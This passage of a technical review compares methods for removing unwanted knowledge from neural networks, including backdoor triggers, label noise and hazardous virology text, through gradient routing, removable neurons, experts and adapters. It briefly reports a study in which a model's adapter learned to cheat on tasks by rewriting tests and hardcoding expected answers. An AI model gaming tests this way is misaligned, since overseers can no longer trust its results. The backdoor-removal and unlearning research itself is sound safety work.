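The table shows averages over the three corruptions and ten discovery rates, from 10% to 100%. "Corrected" is the share of corrupted training images that the network assigns to their true class. The score is this share multiplied by accuracy on clean test images. ResNet-9 was trained on CIFAR-10, and a small Vision Transformer (ViT) on SVHN.

| Method | Corrected (ResNet-9) | Test accuracy (ResNet-9) | Score (ResNet-9) | Score (ViT) |
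|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% | 73.4 | 73.3 |
| NPO | 64.8% | 87.6% | 56.4 | 65.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% | 55.5 | 67.1 |
| Example-tied dropout | 57.0% | 88.0% | 50.1 | 51.4 |
| Retraining without labeled examples | 53.6% | 90.5% | 48.5 | 56.4 |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% | 36.2 | out of memory |
| No treatment | 35.3% | 89.9% | 31.7 | 51.0 |

Retraining does badly on the trigger at low discovery rates, because the network learns the trigger again from the missed images. *Potion* (2024), a paper about triggers, introduced a method of the same name that changes the weights most important to the labeled examples until the network stops giving the bad answers. This method does badly on random errors. They have no common location, so it changes too much and ruins the network. REM was the only method that did well at every level of regularity. On random swaps with half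 of the errors labeled, it corrected 75% to 77% of the corrupted images.

The removable component may account for less of this success than the method's name suggests. Schoepf and colleagues replaced redirection with ordinary fine-tuning on the unlabeled data, but kept pushing the labeled examples out of θ₁. The score was still 69.8, so most of the improvement over NPO alone did not require redirection. REM also did worse when the original network was twice as large, scoring 59.7 on CIFAR-10, though NPO fell to 47.2.

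Schoepf and colleagues warn that if bad examples share a mask from the start of training, the component may pick up general knowledge, which is lost when the component is deleted. Adding the component after training also reduces this risk, because the network already has that knowledge in θ₁.

### Harmful facts that occur once

Learning even random errors seems to change a network's weights in a partly common direction, at least in pretrained networks. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) took networks trained with random wrong answers and briefly fine-tuned them on other images, also with random answers. They then subtracted a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original network. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong answers, this raised a pretrained network's test accuracy from 76.2% to 95.5%, close to the 98.5% it reached with clean training. A network trained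 from scratch improved only from 60.0% to 65.8%. The experiment measured test accuracy, so it doesn't show how many of the individual wrong answers the network forgot.

The distinction is even harder to draw in text. A CIFAR-10 image has a single label to predict, but a document has many tokens, and only some of them may be predictable from other documents. Suppose 1,000 virology documents share a vocabulary, but each states one dangerous fact found nowhere else. A model trained on 999 of them can predict most of the words in the last one. It may predict that the next token is a temperature, but not which temperature.

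Turning off private neurons would probably remove more of the facts than of the vocabulary. In Ghosal and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, turning off an article's neurons mostly removed facts that appeared only in that article. A component trained on 900 labeled documents can learn the vocabulary from them, but they contain none of the facts in the 100 unlabeled ones. The network learns those facts when it trains on the unlabeled documents, and a component that knows the vocabulary will not necessarily absorb them.

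Research on language models suggests that such facts fall between the two extremes. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) places fact retrieval between pure memorization and pure generalization, and notes that the clear division between them comes from work on classifiers. Models can learn rare facts. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that a model learned about 8% of the facts it had seen only one to ten times in a stretch of training. But *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out that a fact stated once may not be isolated, because other text can contain enough information to infer it or make an educated guess.

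Vocabulary probably affects memorization too. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that, in text without duplicates, models memorized documents with many rare words more strongly. A model may therefore memorize a one-off fact less strongly when it is written in common virology terms than when it is written in unusual words.

The image experiments also had an easier goal. Once a classifier stops labeling triggered cats as airplanes, it can label them correctly using what it learned from other cat images. A dangerous fact has no correct replacement, and the developer wants to remove it entirely. The white patch is useless for every other task, so a network loses nothing by forgetting it, whereas much of the vocabulary of dangerous virology is also used in ordinary medicine.

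## Sending labeled data to removable neurons, experts and adapters

REM adds its removable neurons to a network that has already learned the unwanted material. Other designs send labeled documents to a removable component during the network's initial training. For the missed documents, the most important factor is how each design treats unlabeled text.

### Gradient routing

Cloud and colleagues define gradient routing on a graph of the network's calculations. Each node v is a number the network computes, such as a neuron's activation, and arrows lead from it to the nodes u that use it, ending at the loss L. Ordinary training finds the slope of the loss at v by adding up what comes back along those arrows. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a weight α, which the developer can set differently for each example zᵢ:

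∂̃L(zᵢ)/∂̃v = Σ_u αᵢ(v, u) · ∂̃L(zᵢ)/∂̃u · ∂u(zᵢ)/∂v

The tilde marks a slope that the α weights may have altered. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 stops the learning signal along one arrow, and a negative α reverses it, which pushes the affected parameters away from the example. The forward pass doesn't use α.

In the programming library PyTorch, it takes one line per layer:

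`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

Here `act` is the layer's output, and `detach()` returns the same numbers but has them treated as constants, which is called a stop-gradient. If an activation is 10 and its mask is 0.3, the line computes 3 + 7. The next layer still receives 10, but only the 3 depends on the layer's weights, so the gradient passed back is 30% of its normal size.

Controlling which examples update a set of weights doesn't fully control what those weights can do. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other, and penalized large values in the code. A new decoder that saw only the second half reconstructed 5 to 9 with an average error of 0.08 and 0 to 4 with an error of 0.32, so the split worked. But when they trained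 an ordinary network only on 5 to 9, without the penalty, its code could be used to reconstruct 0 to 4 equally well, because the two sets of digits are made of the same strokes.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues call their three-step procedure for language models Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA). They tested it on an eight-layer model with 28 million parameters and a set of children's stories. The forget data were the 20% of stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland.

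They added 64 neurons to the MLP in each of the first five layers and trained the model from scratch. On the labeled forest stories, they scaled the gradient at the original neurons in those layers according to how typical each word was of forest stories. The multiplier was −0.75 for "tree", which occurs only in forest stories, and 1 for "the". For "bird", which is about four times as common in forest stories as elsewhere, it works out at about 0.27. The added neurons always received the full gradient. After training, they deleted the 320 added neurons and fine-tuned the rest of the model on 64 retain stories, usually for no more than two steps.

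A control model went through the same expansion, deletion and fine-tuning without routing. Deleting its extra neurons made almost no difference, so the removal depended on the routing.

When every forest story was labeled, filtering was still the better method, and its effect was the hardest to reverse by fine-tuning on 64 forest stories. RMU raised the loss on forest stories the most at first, but fine-tuning removed most of that increase. After a correction for its general damage to the model, ERA resisted fine-tuning about as well as RMU, and combining the two worked better than using either alone.

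The damage is visible in the models' writing. Given an opening line about a big oak tree, a filtered model wrote a fluent story about a shiny oak called Bob who went shopping for thread, while the ERA model wrote about birds and squirrels in broken sentences.

The repair step matters even more in a larger model. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers but by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. They then fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on web pages and retrained it on two of the biology papers. Afterward, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology papers and 0.03 above on web pages.

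### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues changed both what the component contains and how routing works. Their method, Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), sets aside attention heads as well as neurons in every layer. In the English and Spanish story model, the component contained one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer.

SGTM divides the training data into three pools:

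- **Labeled forget data** pass through the whole network. The software computes every gradient as usual, then sets the gradients of the kept weights to zero, so only the component learns.
- **Labeled retain data** are documents that a classifier is confident are harmless. They run with the component switched off, so only the kept weights learn, and they learn to work without the component.
- **Unlabeled data** train the network normally. Everything is on, and everything updates.

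After training, the developer sets the component's weights to zero.

The retain pool requires an extra label, but only on a sample of the harmless text. Shilov and colleagues put 25% of the English stories in this pool. In their Wikipedia experiment, they used 10% of the articles outside biology. The rest of the harmless text was unlabeled, so the component also learned from a lot of ordinary writing.

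The mask acts in a different place than in Cloud and colleagues' version. Suppose a number x = 1 feeds two neurons, one kept and one removable. Each has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 0.5, so both activations are 1 and the network's output is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. For a labeled forget example, the target output is 2 and the loss is half the squared error. The table gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and to x. The slope for x carries the learning signal back to earlier layers.

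| | Ordinary training | Mask on the kept neuron's activation gradient | Mask on the kept weights' gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept neuron, input weight | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Kept neuron, output weight | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Removable neuron, input weight | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Removable neuron, output weight | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Signal to earlier layers (x) | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |

Masking the activation gradient, as in ERA, stops the signal at the kept neuron, so its input weight doesn't change. Its output weight is on the other side of the mask, so it still changes, rising from 0.5 to 0.6 with a step size of 0.1. After the developer deletes the removable neuron, the network outputs 0.6 instead of 0.5, so a little of the forget example has leaked even though it had a label. The mask also halves the signal to earlier layers, which distorts what they learn. Masking the weights' own gradients avoids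 both problems.

In the ERA story model, forget data could therefore change the output weights of the original neurons in the routed layers, the attention heads, the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) and the last three layers. Of the parameters kept after removal, SGTM lets forget data change only a few in the normalization layers, which rescale activations. In the Spanish experiment, Shilov and colleagues also let Spanish text update the embeddings.

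These openings affected the results when Shilov and colleagues removed biology from the Wikipedia model. A version of SGTM that let biology articles update the output weights had a lower loss on general text but a worse trade-off between keeping general knowledge and losing biology. With ERA-style activation masking, the finished model had roughly the same losses as a filtered model only 20% of the way through training.

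Strict masking can leave the full model weak in the masked subject, which is a drawback for developers who also want to offer that model to trusted users. Before deletion, the default SGTM model performed only as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Biology articles could update just one head and 64 neurons per layer, which was evidently too little to learn the subject well. A looser version used 256 neurons per layer and let biology articles update the embeddings and MLP output weights. It reached the equivalent of 70% of the compute before deletion and 12% after, compared with 1% for the default model after deletion and about 5% for the filtered models.

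### One expert per domain

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced every MLP in a transformer with eight experts, one for each source of text, such as court opinions, medical papers or Reddit comments. During training, a court opinion passes through and updates only the legal expert in each layer, along with the attention heads and embeddings that all sources share.

To test removal, they switched off one expert at a time in their smallest model and compared the result with a model retrained without that source. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. On court opinions, perplexity rose from 8.9 to 20.9 without the legal expert, compared with 22.7 in the retrained model. Averaged over the eight sources, it rose from 18.2 to 28.5, compared with 30.6 after retraining. Most of what the model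 had learned specifically about a source therefore seems to have been in that source's expert. But the shared attention heads and embeddings were also trained on court opinions, and Gururangan and colleagues caution that removing an expert doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten the source's content.

DEMix is a poor fit for rare harmful text because its experts can't use what the others have learned. An expert that handles 1% of the data has to learn grammar and common words from that 1%. Cloud and colleagues point out that even if one expert has learned a feature, training still pushes another expert to learn it, because the first expert's output is missing from the second's forward pass. This helps explain why DEMix failed when the researchers removed some of the labels.

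### Experts chosen by a learned router

In most mixture-of-experts models, a learned gate, or router, scores every expert for each token, and the layer's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of the few experts with the highest scores. Recent ablation studies suggest that finding and deleting the experts that run on virology text usually wouldn't work, although it would need no special training.

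An expert can be active on a subject without being necessary for it. In *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026), removing 123 "vision-exclusive" experts from Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a model that processes both images and text, lowered its average score on five tests by 1.0 point, the same as removing 123 experts at random. Removing experts that were heavily used on images but also processed text lowered the average by 13.5 points.

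One reason is that the other experts can cover for a missing one. *RAZOR* (2026) says that after a deletion, the surviving experts' weights grow to compensate, and the router may promote an expert it hadn't selected. In *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), removing seven of the eight active experts at one layer of the model OLMoE raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average at each of the five early and middle layers tested, but removing only two at the last layer raised it by 0.155.

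A model can depend heavily on a few of its experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deleting three experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86 and made its output repetitive, while deleting three others raised perplexity only to 8.71. A developer who deletes experts by subject could therefore remove almost nothing or ruin the model.

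A learned router can also spread one subject over many experts. *From Facts to Personas* (2026), a paper on removing fictional characters from role-playing models, found that a standard router sent tokens to experts based on context patterns rather than character. Knowledge of different characters ended up in overlapping experts, so no character had a separate set of experts to delete.

Single neurons are a better target than whole experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranked neurons by their importance to a subject and set the top 10% to zero. In all six models tested, removing the code neurons cut scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less. Removing the same number of neurons with a pruning method designed to preserve ability lowered the scores by less than five points. Some abilities were harder to remove. Models that lost the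 neurons chosen for Chinese multiple-choice questions still scored between 24% and 47% on two such tests. The models were tested right after deletion, so the results don't show how quickly fine-tuning would restore the abilities.

According to *GRIP* (2026), ordinary unlearning, which trains a model to fail on forget data, can teach a learned router to send questions about that data to experts that contain less of the relevant knowledge. The experts that contain more of it stay intact, and someone who can manipulate the router can reach them again.

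*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to control routing in a pretrained mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, its method, REX, finds the experts that run more often on hazardous text than on general text, adds copies of them as removable experts, and weakens the originals. Hazardous text can then update only the copies and the router. On general text, REX bars the router from choosing the copies, so the model has to process that text without them. The attention heads and embeddings stay frozen.

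The bar on the copies applies only during this stage, so the router also has to learn to avoid them unprompted. REX adds a penalty based on z̄, the average share of the routing weight that goes to the copies:

λ_h · max(0, τ_h − z̄) on hazardous text, and λ_s · max(0, z̄ − τ_s) on general text

The penalty applies when the copies get less than a share τ_h of the hazardous text or more than a share τ_s of the general text, and the λs set its strength. Another term keeps the copies' scores on general text below the cutoff for selection.

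On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, by 48.4 percentage points. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by less than three points. Some hazardous knowledge survived in the original experts and the frozen weights, so Jin and colleagues then applied RMU lightly. This brought the WMDP-Bio score to 32.4%, compared with 83.2% for the original model and 25% for guessing.

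Jin and colleagues also report that after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, their model's score rose only to 42.8%, while a model treated with RMU alone went from 44.1% to 78.3%. The comparison favors REX because the developer reattaches the copies before this fine-tuning and deletes them again afterwards, so the copies can take up some of the relearning. An outsider who fine-tunes the public model doesn't have the copies. The result is encouraging for a developer who wants to keep training a model, but it doesn't test relearning in the public version.

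### A shared core with small modules

Roland and colleagues keep DEMix's separate modules but add a large MLP that always runs. Their design, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), computes each MLP layer as

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the large core MLP, and every other Eᵢ is a small module for one restricted subject. Each mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. A virology module can therefore use the core's grammar and general biology, and needs to add only what is particular to virology.

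Three settings control the training batches. One of these, the auxiliary factor, sets how often each restricted subject appears in them. When it is set to one, each subject appears as often as it does in the data.

For each batch on a restricted subject, the core and the matching module both run and the module always updates, but the kept weights update only with a probability equal to the auxiliary spread. At a spread of 0.5, half of the labeled virology batches train the kept weights too. GRAM is designed to train the kept weights on some labeled forget data because this improves the model's general ability and its performance with the modules on. In a series of runs on children's stories, raising the spread from 0 to 1 improved both but steadily weakened removal.

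Core robustness is the probability that a randomly chosen module runs and updates during a batch of general text. If it is 0, the modules never train on general text, and switching one on makes the model worse at it. If it is 1, some module is always on, so the core comes to depend on the modules and performs badly without them. Roland and colleagues found that values between 0.2 and 0.5 worked well.

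The main alternative tested against GRAM, called branching, uses no routing. It trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and fine-tunes a separate LoRA adapter for each restricted subject, with some general text mixed in. If the labels are complete, branching avoids two of the main risks. The frozen model has never seen the restricted text, so nothing from that text can leak, and it has never run with an adapter, so it can't depend on one. Deleting the adapter leaves an ordinary filtered model.

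#### Results with complete labels

The smaller experiment trained models with about 26 million parameters on two million children's stories covering 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and bygone eras, had their own modules. The table compares methods by compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be maximally uncertain about the data it should forget. For the last column, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 128 sequences from each removed topic.

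| Method | General stories | Restricted topics left on | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA branching | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Even a filtered model scores 0.78 on topics it has never seen, because a story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other children's story. GRAM comes within 0.02 of filtering in every column. LoRA branching scores lower on removed topics, but also on general stories, so some of the difference on removed topics probably reflects a weaker model.

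DEMix did badly everywhere. Roland and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared core, which means each expert must learn basic language on its own from little data. This explanation fits the four restricted topics better than the general stories, because the general stories covered the other 44 topics.

GRAM also worked with more modules. Roland and colleagues raised the number of restricted topics from four to 20 while keeping their combined share of the training data at 20%. The score on general stories stayed near 0.88, and topics whose modules were left on scored 0.89 to 0.91. Removed topics scored between 0.65 and 0.74, and their scores rose modestly as the number of topics grew.

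The larger experiment used 800-million-parameter models and more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the training data. The general data included other scientific papers in the same format, so that a module couldn't look useful just by learning how papers are laid out.

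GRAM and LoRA branching both performed close to filtering on general text, on subjects whose components were left on, and on subjects whose components were removed. They also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering. Filtering needed five training runs to produce a general model and four specialist ones, while GRAM needed a single run with the same compute as one ordinary model. Roland and colleagues note that the setting suits adapters, which have limited capacity, because there was little restricted data and the models were trained on it only briefly.

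The training method seems to matter more than the type of module. When Roland and colleagues trained LoRA adapters by GRAM's rules and small MLPs by branching in 100-million-parameter models, the results depended mostly on the training method and very little on the module type.

How the training software combines gradients can matter more. To save memory, developers often add up the gradients from several small batches before each update. Unless the software keeps them apart, a virology module's gradient mixes with gradients from general text. In one comparison at 200 million parameters, with a single run per setting, separating them raised GRAM's score on restricted subjects whose modules were left on from 0.75 to 1.11. The score on removed subjects hardly changed, at 0.70 and 0.69. The 800-million-parameter GRAM models were trained without this separation, so Roland and colleagues had to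 show them the restricted subjects three or four times as often.

#### Several modules at once

A hospital laboratory might need a model that knows virology and specialized code but not nuclear physics. One GRAM model with four modules that can each be turned on or off has 16 possible configurations. Roland and colleagues point out that filtering would need a separate training run for each one.

Roland and colleagues tested this by comparing the 800-million-parameter models with only the virology module on and with all four on. GRAM's virology score was the same in both cases, even though at most one module had been on at any time during training. LoRA branching got worse in every category when all four adapters were on. Each adapter had learned to correct the frozen model on its own, so there was no reason to expect the four corrections to work together. But GRAM's modules were also trained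 separately, and the researchers say they have no clear explanation for why these combine better. They compared two of the 16 configurations.

### How each design treats unlabeled text

With complete labels, several of these designs come close to filtering, and LoRA branching is filtering with an adapter added afterwards. When labels are missing, the designs differ in whether the removable component is on during training. A component that is off when the model trains on an unlabeled virology paper can't learn from that paper or reduce what the kept weights learn from it. DEMix, REX and LoRA branching treat unlabeled text as general text, so the kept weights learn it without the component. ERA, SGTM and GRAM leave the component on, which makes absorption possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the kept weights also update.

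| Design | What selects the component in training | Does it run on unlabeled text? | Weights that unlabeled text updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | Labels and word frequencies steer gradients to the added neurons | Yes | All |
| SGTM | Labels steer gradients to reserved neurons and heads | Yes | All |
| DEMix | The document's domain label | No; the general expert runs instead | General expert, attention and embeddings |
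| Ordinary mixture of experts | A learned router, token by token | No component is set aside; any expert may run | Chosen experts, router and shared weights |
| REX | A learned router, trained with labels | No; the router can't choose the copies | Original experts and router |
| LoRA branching | Labels, after general training ends | Not while the main model trains | The main model, and later any adapter trained with general text mixed in |
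| GRAM | The document's subject label | Yes, every module | All |

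## Why learning from unlabeled examples might follow the labeled ones

When the component stays on for unlabeled text, as in ERA, SGTM and GRAM, a virology paper that the classifier missed updates both the component and the kept weights. Cloud and colleagues proposed a reason why most of the learning might still end up in the component. Their argument concerns features, meaning anything that part of a network has learned to detect or produce, such as a mention of a virus. It has three premises:

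1. Labeled examples give the component features that are useful beyond those examples.
2. These features are active on related unlabeled examples, where they reduce the model's error.
3. Because the error is smaller, the kept weights don't learn the same features.

Cloud and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis to explain their results and call the learning dynamics of gradient routing an open question.

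### Features that reach beyond the labels

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues labeled only a single word, "California". A transformer passes a list of numbers for each token from layer to layer, and each layer reads the list and adds to it. Whenever the next token was "California", the researchers let the learning signal pass through layers 6 to 18 of a 303-million-parameter model only via the first number in the list. After training, "California" was the token whose output weights lined up best with that number, and the top ten also included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento. Changing this number midway through the network made the model write largely about California and other states.

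This fits the first premise, but related words have similar output weights in any language model. The test didn't measure whether the rest of the network had also learned about Oregon.

Their virology model is better evidence, because they deleted the component. The lasting rise in the loss on biology papers was 0.18, and it was still 0.17 when the researchers left the 20 routed words out of the calculation. The component had therefore learned to help with many words that nobody had routed to it.

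Ward and colleagues found limits to this breadth. Their removable adapter learned to cheat on arithmetic puzzles, mostly by rewriting the test. They then gave the model programming problems in the same format. With the adapter on, the model cheated on 40% of them, mostly by writing the expected answers into its code, a trick the puzzles did not allow. The original model cheated on 12%, and the model cheated on 10% after the adapter was deleted. But when the researchers tried five other prompt formats, cheating rose clearly in only one. The adapter had learned something more general than one trick, though much of what it learned depended on how the task was presented.

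The premise also fails for a dangerous fact that appears only in one unlabeled document, because no labeled example can teach it.

### The component has to take part

The second premise fails in DEMix because its forget expert is off for unlabeled forget stories. This is consistent with DEMix's failure when labels were missing. But DEMix isn't a clean test of the premise, because its experts also learn from separate data and share less of the network. A cleaner test would keep one design and change only whether the component is on for unlabeled text. Even a component that is on will leave the whole error for itself and the rest of the model to correct if it predicts an unlabeled forget document badly.

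### A toy model of the split

A two-parameter model can illustrate how much the kept weights still learn when all three premises hold. Suppose the network outputs (a + b)x, where a is the kept weight and b is the removable component, and the correct output is x. Both a and b start at zero. Deleting b leaves the output ax, so a = 0 means none of the unwanted ability remains and a = 1 means all of it does.

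Labeled examples update only b, while unlabeled ones update both at the same rate. Let r = 1 − a − b be the remaining error, d the discovery rate and η the step size, and let x² = 1. Averaged over the forget data, each step changes the weights by

Δa = η(1 − d)r and Δb = ηr

The component learns from every example and the kept weight only from the unlabeled ones, so a is always 1 − d times b. Learning stops when a + b = 1, which gives

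a = (1 − d)/(2 − d)

With half of the forget data labeled, a ends at one third. With 80% labeled, it ends at one sixth. Under data filtering, only the unlabeled examples remain and there is no b, so a ends at 1 unless all the forget data is labeled. This overstates how much a model would learn under filtering, because the toy model trains until no error is left, and a real model may see too few unlabeled examples to reach that point.

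With no labels, a ends at one half because the two weights divide the error equally. Labels lower that figure by letting b reduce the error before a has learned much. They help more if b trains on the labeled examples first. If b has already reached 0.9 when the mixed training begins, only 0.1 of the error is left to divide, and at a discovery rate of 50% a ends at 0.03 instead of 0.33. If all the unlabeled examples come first, a reaches one half and the labels come too late to help.

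#### What the optimizer changes

The third premise assumes that a small error leads to a small update. This holds for plain gradient descent, but Cloud and colleagues, Shilov and colleagues, and Roland and colleagues all trained their language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's recent gradients, so it scales up gradients that are consistently small.

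In the toy model, this can cancel the benefit of the labels completely. Suppose every update averages over a large batch in which a share d of the examples is labeled. The gradient for a is then 1 − d times the gradient for b. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, which removes this factor, so both weights take identical steps. As a result, a ends at one half at any discovery rate below 100%.

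This problem should be smaller in a real network. The kept weights also train on retain data, whose gradients largely determine the optimizer's running estimate of gradient size, so a small gradient from a rare virology paper still produces a small step. The problem is more serious when forget data make up much of the training data, as they can in reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues therefore changed the optimizer to estimate gradient sizes as if no routing had taken place, which preserves the difference between the two adapters.

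#### When labeled data push the kept weights away

Low ability after deletion doesn't always mean that the component absorbed what the model learned. In ERA, labeled forest stories also trained the original neurons, with a multiplier of −0.75 for the most typical words. Adding that rule to the toy model gives

a = (1 − 1.75d)/(2 − 1.75d)

At a discovery rate of 50%, a falls from 0.33 to 0.11. At 80%, a is −0.67 and b must rise to 1.67 to compensate. Deleting b then leaves a network that gives actively wrong answers. If loss on forget data is the only measure, the high loss makes this look like very thorough removal.

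Cloud and colleagues worried about this "internal tug of war" and ran a preliminary check. If the kept weights had mainly learned to avoid the routed words, the ERA model should have done especially badly on those words. Compared with a filtered model, its average loss was lower on the routed words of forest stories and higher on the other words. That counts against the tug of war as the main explanation. SGTM avoids the problem by setting the multiplier to zero.

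### Whether the split lasts

In the toy model, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the data equally well. Once the error reaches zero, training does nothing to keep the unwanted ability in b.

One of Cloud and colleagues' own experiments suggests that this can matter. They trained a simulated agent to walk to two kinds of squares on a small grid, using a network with two experts and a learned gate that set how much each contributed. When they could see which kind of square the agent had reached, they updated only the matching expert, and otherwise they updated both. The experts specialized as intended with the learned gate. When they fixed the gate so that both experts always contributed equally, the arrangement closest to the toy model, the experts specialized early in training but on average lost that specialization later.

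In *Action Shaping*, a related paper on robot control, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a second output layer, or head, to a network during training and removed it afterwards. The original layer computes Wz from the network's internal values z, and the extra head adds αHz, where α is a single trainable number. The total is unchanged if W becomes W − λH and α becomes α + λ, for any λ. The loss is therefore the same whether an ability is stored in the head or in W.

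Random noise in the updates can, however. When α is zero, small random changes to H don't affect the output, so this is the most stable way to divide the work. Chen and colleagues prove that α decays toward zero under an idealized form of noisy gradient descent. In their experiments on 20 simulated tasks, α rose early in training and then fell without intervention, and removing the head at the end barely affected performance. They also call this absorption, but it runs in the opposite direction, with the kept weights taking over what the removable part had learned. A developer removing harmful knowledge wants to prevent this.

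The effect depends on the original layer being able to reproduce the head's contribution exactly. With a nonlinear head, α stayed away from zero, and removing the head lowered the score by 0.44 to 0.78 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. The original layer also failed to take over the head's contribution when the original weights were frozen. The added neurons in ERA, SGTM and GRAM are nonlinear, and the kept neurons can usually only approximate them, so those designs are probably less prone to the effect. A LoRA adapter trained together with the matrix it modifies would meet the condition, because the matrix can take over the adapter's whole product BA. Normal LoRA training avoids this by freezing the matrix.

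Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can also undo a head start. In the toy model trained with plain gradient descent, weak weight decay slowly pulls a back toward (1 − d)/(2 − d), however well b was trained beforehand. Cloud and colleagues used weight decay for their story models but not for the grid agent, so it can't explain why the agent's experts lost their specialization.

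### Smaller updates or a smaller share

How much a missed example teaches the kept weights depends on the size of the whole update and on the share of it that reaches them. Ward and colleagues treat these as separate mechanisms. (They add one that exists only in reinforcement learning, where the model may try fewer of the cheats that the monitor misses.)

The first mechanism is called inoculation. If the component already makes the unwanted behavior likely during training, an example of that behavior causes only a small update to both the component and the kept weights. For a language model, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose the kept weights alone would give the next word of a missed virology paper a probability of 0.2, and the component raises it to 0.9. The size of the slope then falls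 from 0.8 to 0.1.

Ward and colleagues call the second mechanism "absorption", a narrower use of a word that usually describes the outcome. If the component already has features related to cheating, an update may strengthen those features instead of building new ones in the kept weights. The update could be as large as before, but a smaller share of it would go to the kept weights.

The two-parameter model contains only inoculation, because an unlabeled example always changes a and b equally. A slightly more realistic version has both mechanisms. A neuron has an input weight and an output weight, and its contribution depends on their product. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the weights of a neuron that already contributes a lot change faster. In this version, a and b are each the product of two equal weights, starting at 0.01, and an unlabeled example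 changes a and b in proportion to their current sizes. With half of the forget data labeled, a ends at about 0.10, compared with 0.33 in the two-parameter model. With 80% labeled, it ends at about 0.03, compared with 0.17.

The same effect can work against the developer. If the kept weight starts at 0.1 because it already has related features, and the component still starts at 0.01, then a ends at 0.62 with half the data labeled. A network that has learned a lot of ordinary biology before the component is added might therefore store new virology mostly in its kept weights.

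The 2024 argument mainly describes inoculation, since its last step is that a smaller error leads to less learning elsewhere. Cloud and colleagues only briefly mention the other mechanism, when they add that absorption may amplify the features that cause it. Later papers cite the same argument but describe less of it. Shilov and colleagues write that updates from unlabeled examples go to the designated parameters, and Roland and colleagues write that updates concentrate in the matching module. Roland and colleagues add that they don't know whether direct investigation would support this account.

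The mechanisms also reinforce each other. In both toy models, the change to a in a single update depends on the remaining error and on a itself, not on how much b changes at the same time. A faster-learning component helps by leaving less error for the next example, which is the inoculation mechanism.

### What gradient sizes show

The most direct test so far comes from Shilov and colleagues, who measured gradients in their 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. They fed it test stories in both languages with no masking, as if every story were unlabeled. They then calculated the relative update size for the removable component and the kept weights separately, dividing the length of the gradient by the length of the weights, |∇θ|/|θ|.

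Spanish stories produced much larger relative updates in the component than English stories did. Spanish stories also updated the component more than the kept weights, while English stories updated the kept weights more. Shilov and colleagues conclude that absorption occurs in practice.

The result is much weaker for the kept weights, on which leakage depends. English stories updated them only slightly more than Spanish stories did. Shilov and colleagues found this hard to reconcile with how little Spanish their models retained when some of the labels were missing. They suggest that the direction of an update may matter as well as its size, so a Spanish story could change many kept weights without making them much better at Spanish.

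There are other reasons not to rely heavily on this test. The model had trained with perfect labels, so the test measured how a finished model would respond to its first unlabeled Spanish stories. It didn't measure what happens early in training, when the component has learned little and the toy model leaks the most. The test also didn't include an ordinary model for comparison, so it can't show whether the component made updates to the kept weights smaller.

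Dividing by the size of the weights can also hide how much more one part changed in total. The component held only about 3% of each layer, so if individual weights are about equally large in both parts, equal relative updates would mean that the kept weights changed more than five times as much in total. The measure can also fail to show that one part has a smaller share of the learning. In the toy model with two weights per neuron, the relative gradient is the same for a and b at every step, even when nearly all of the learning happens in b.

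Ward and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small reinforcement learning experiments and found that the gradients did not separate strongly between their two adapters. This is a weak negative result, because they mention it in one sentence and give no figures. But their adapters were the same size, which removes one of the problems with the earlier comparison. They also describe their evidence for the narrow kind of absorption as weak.

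### An experiment to tell them apart

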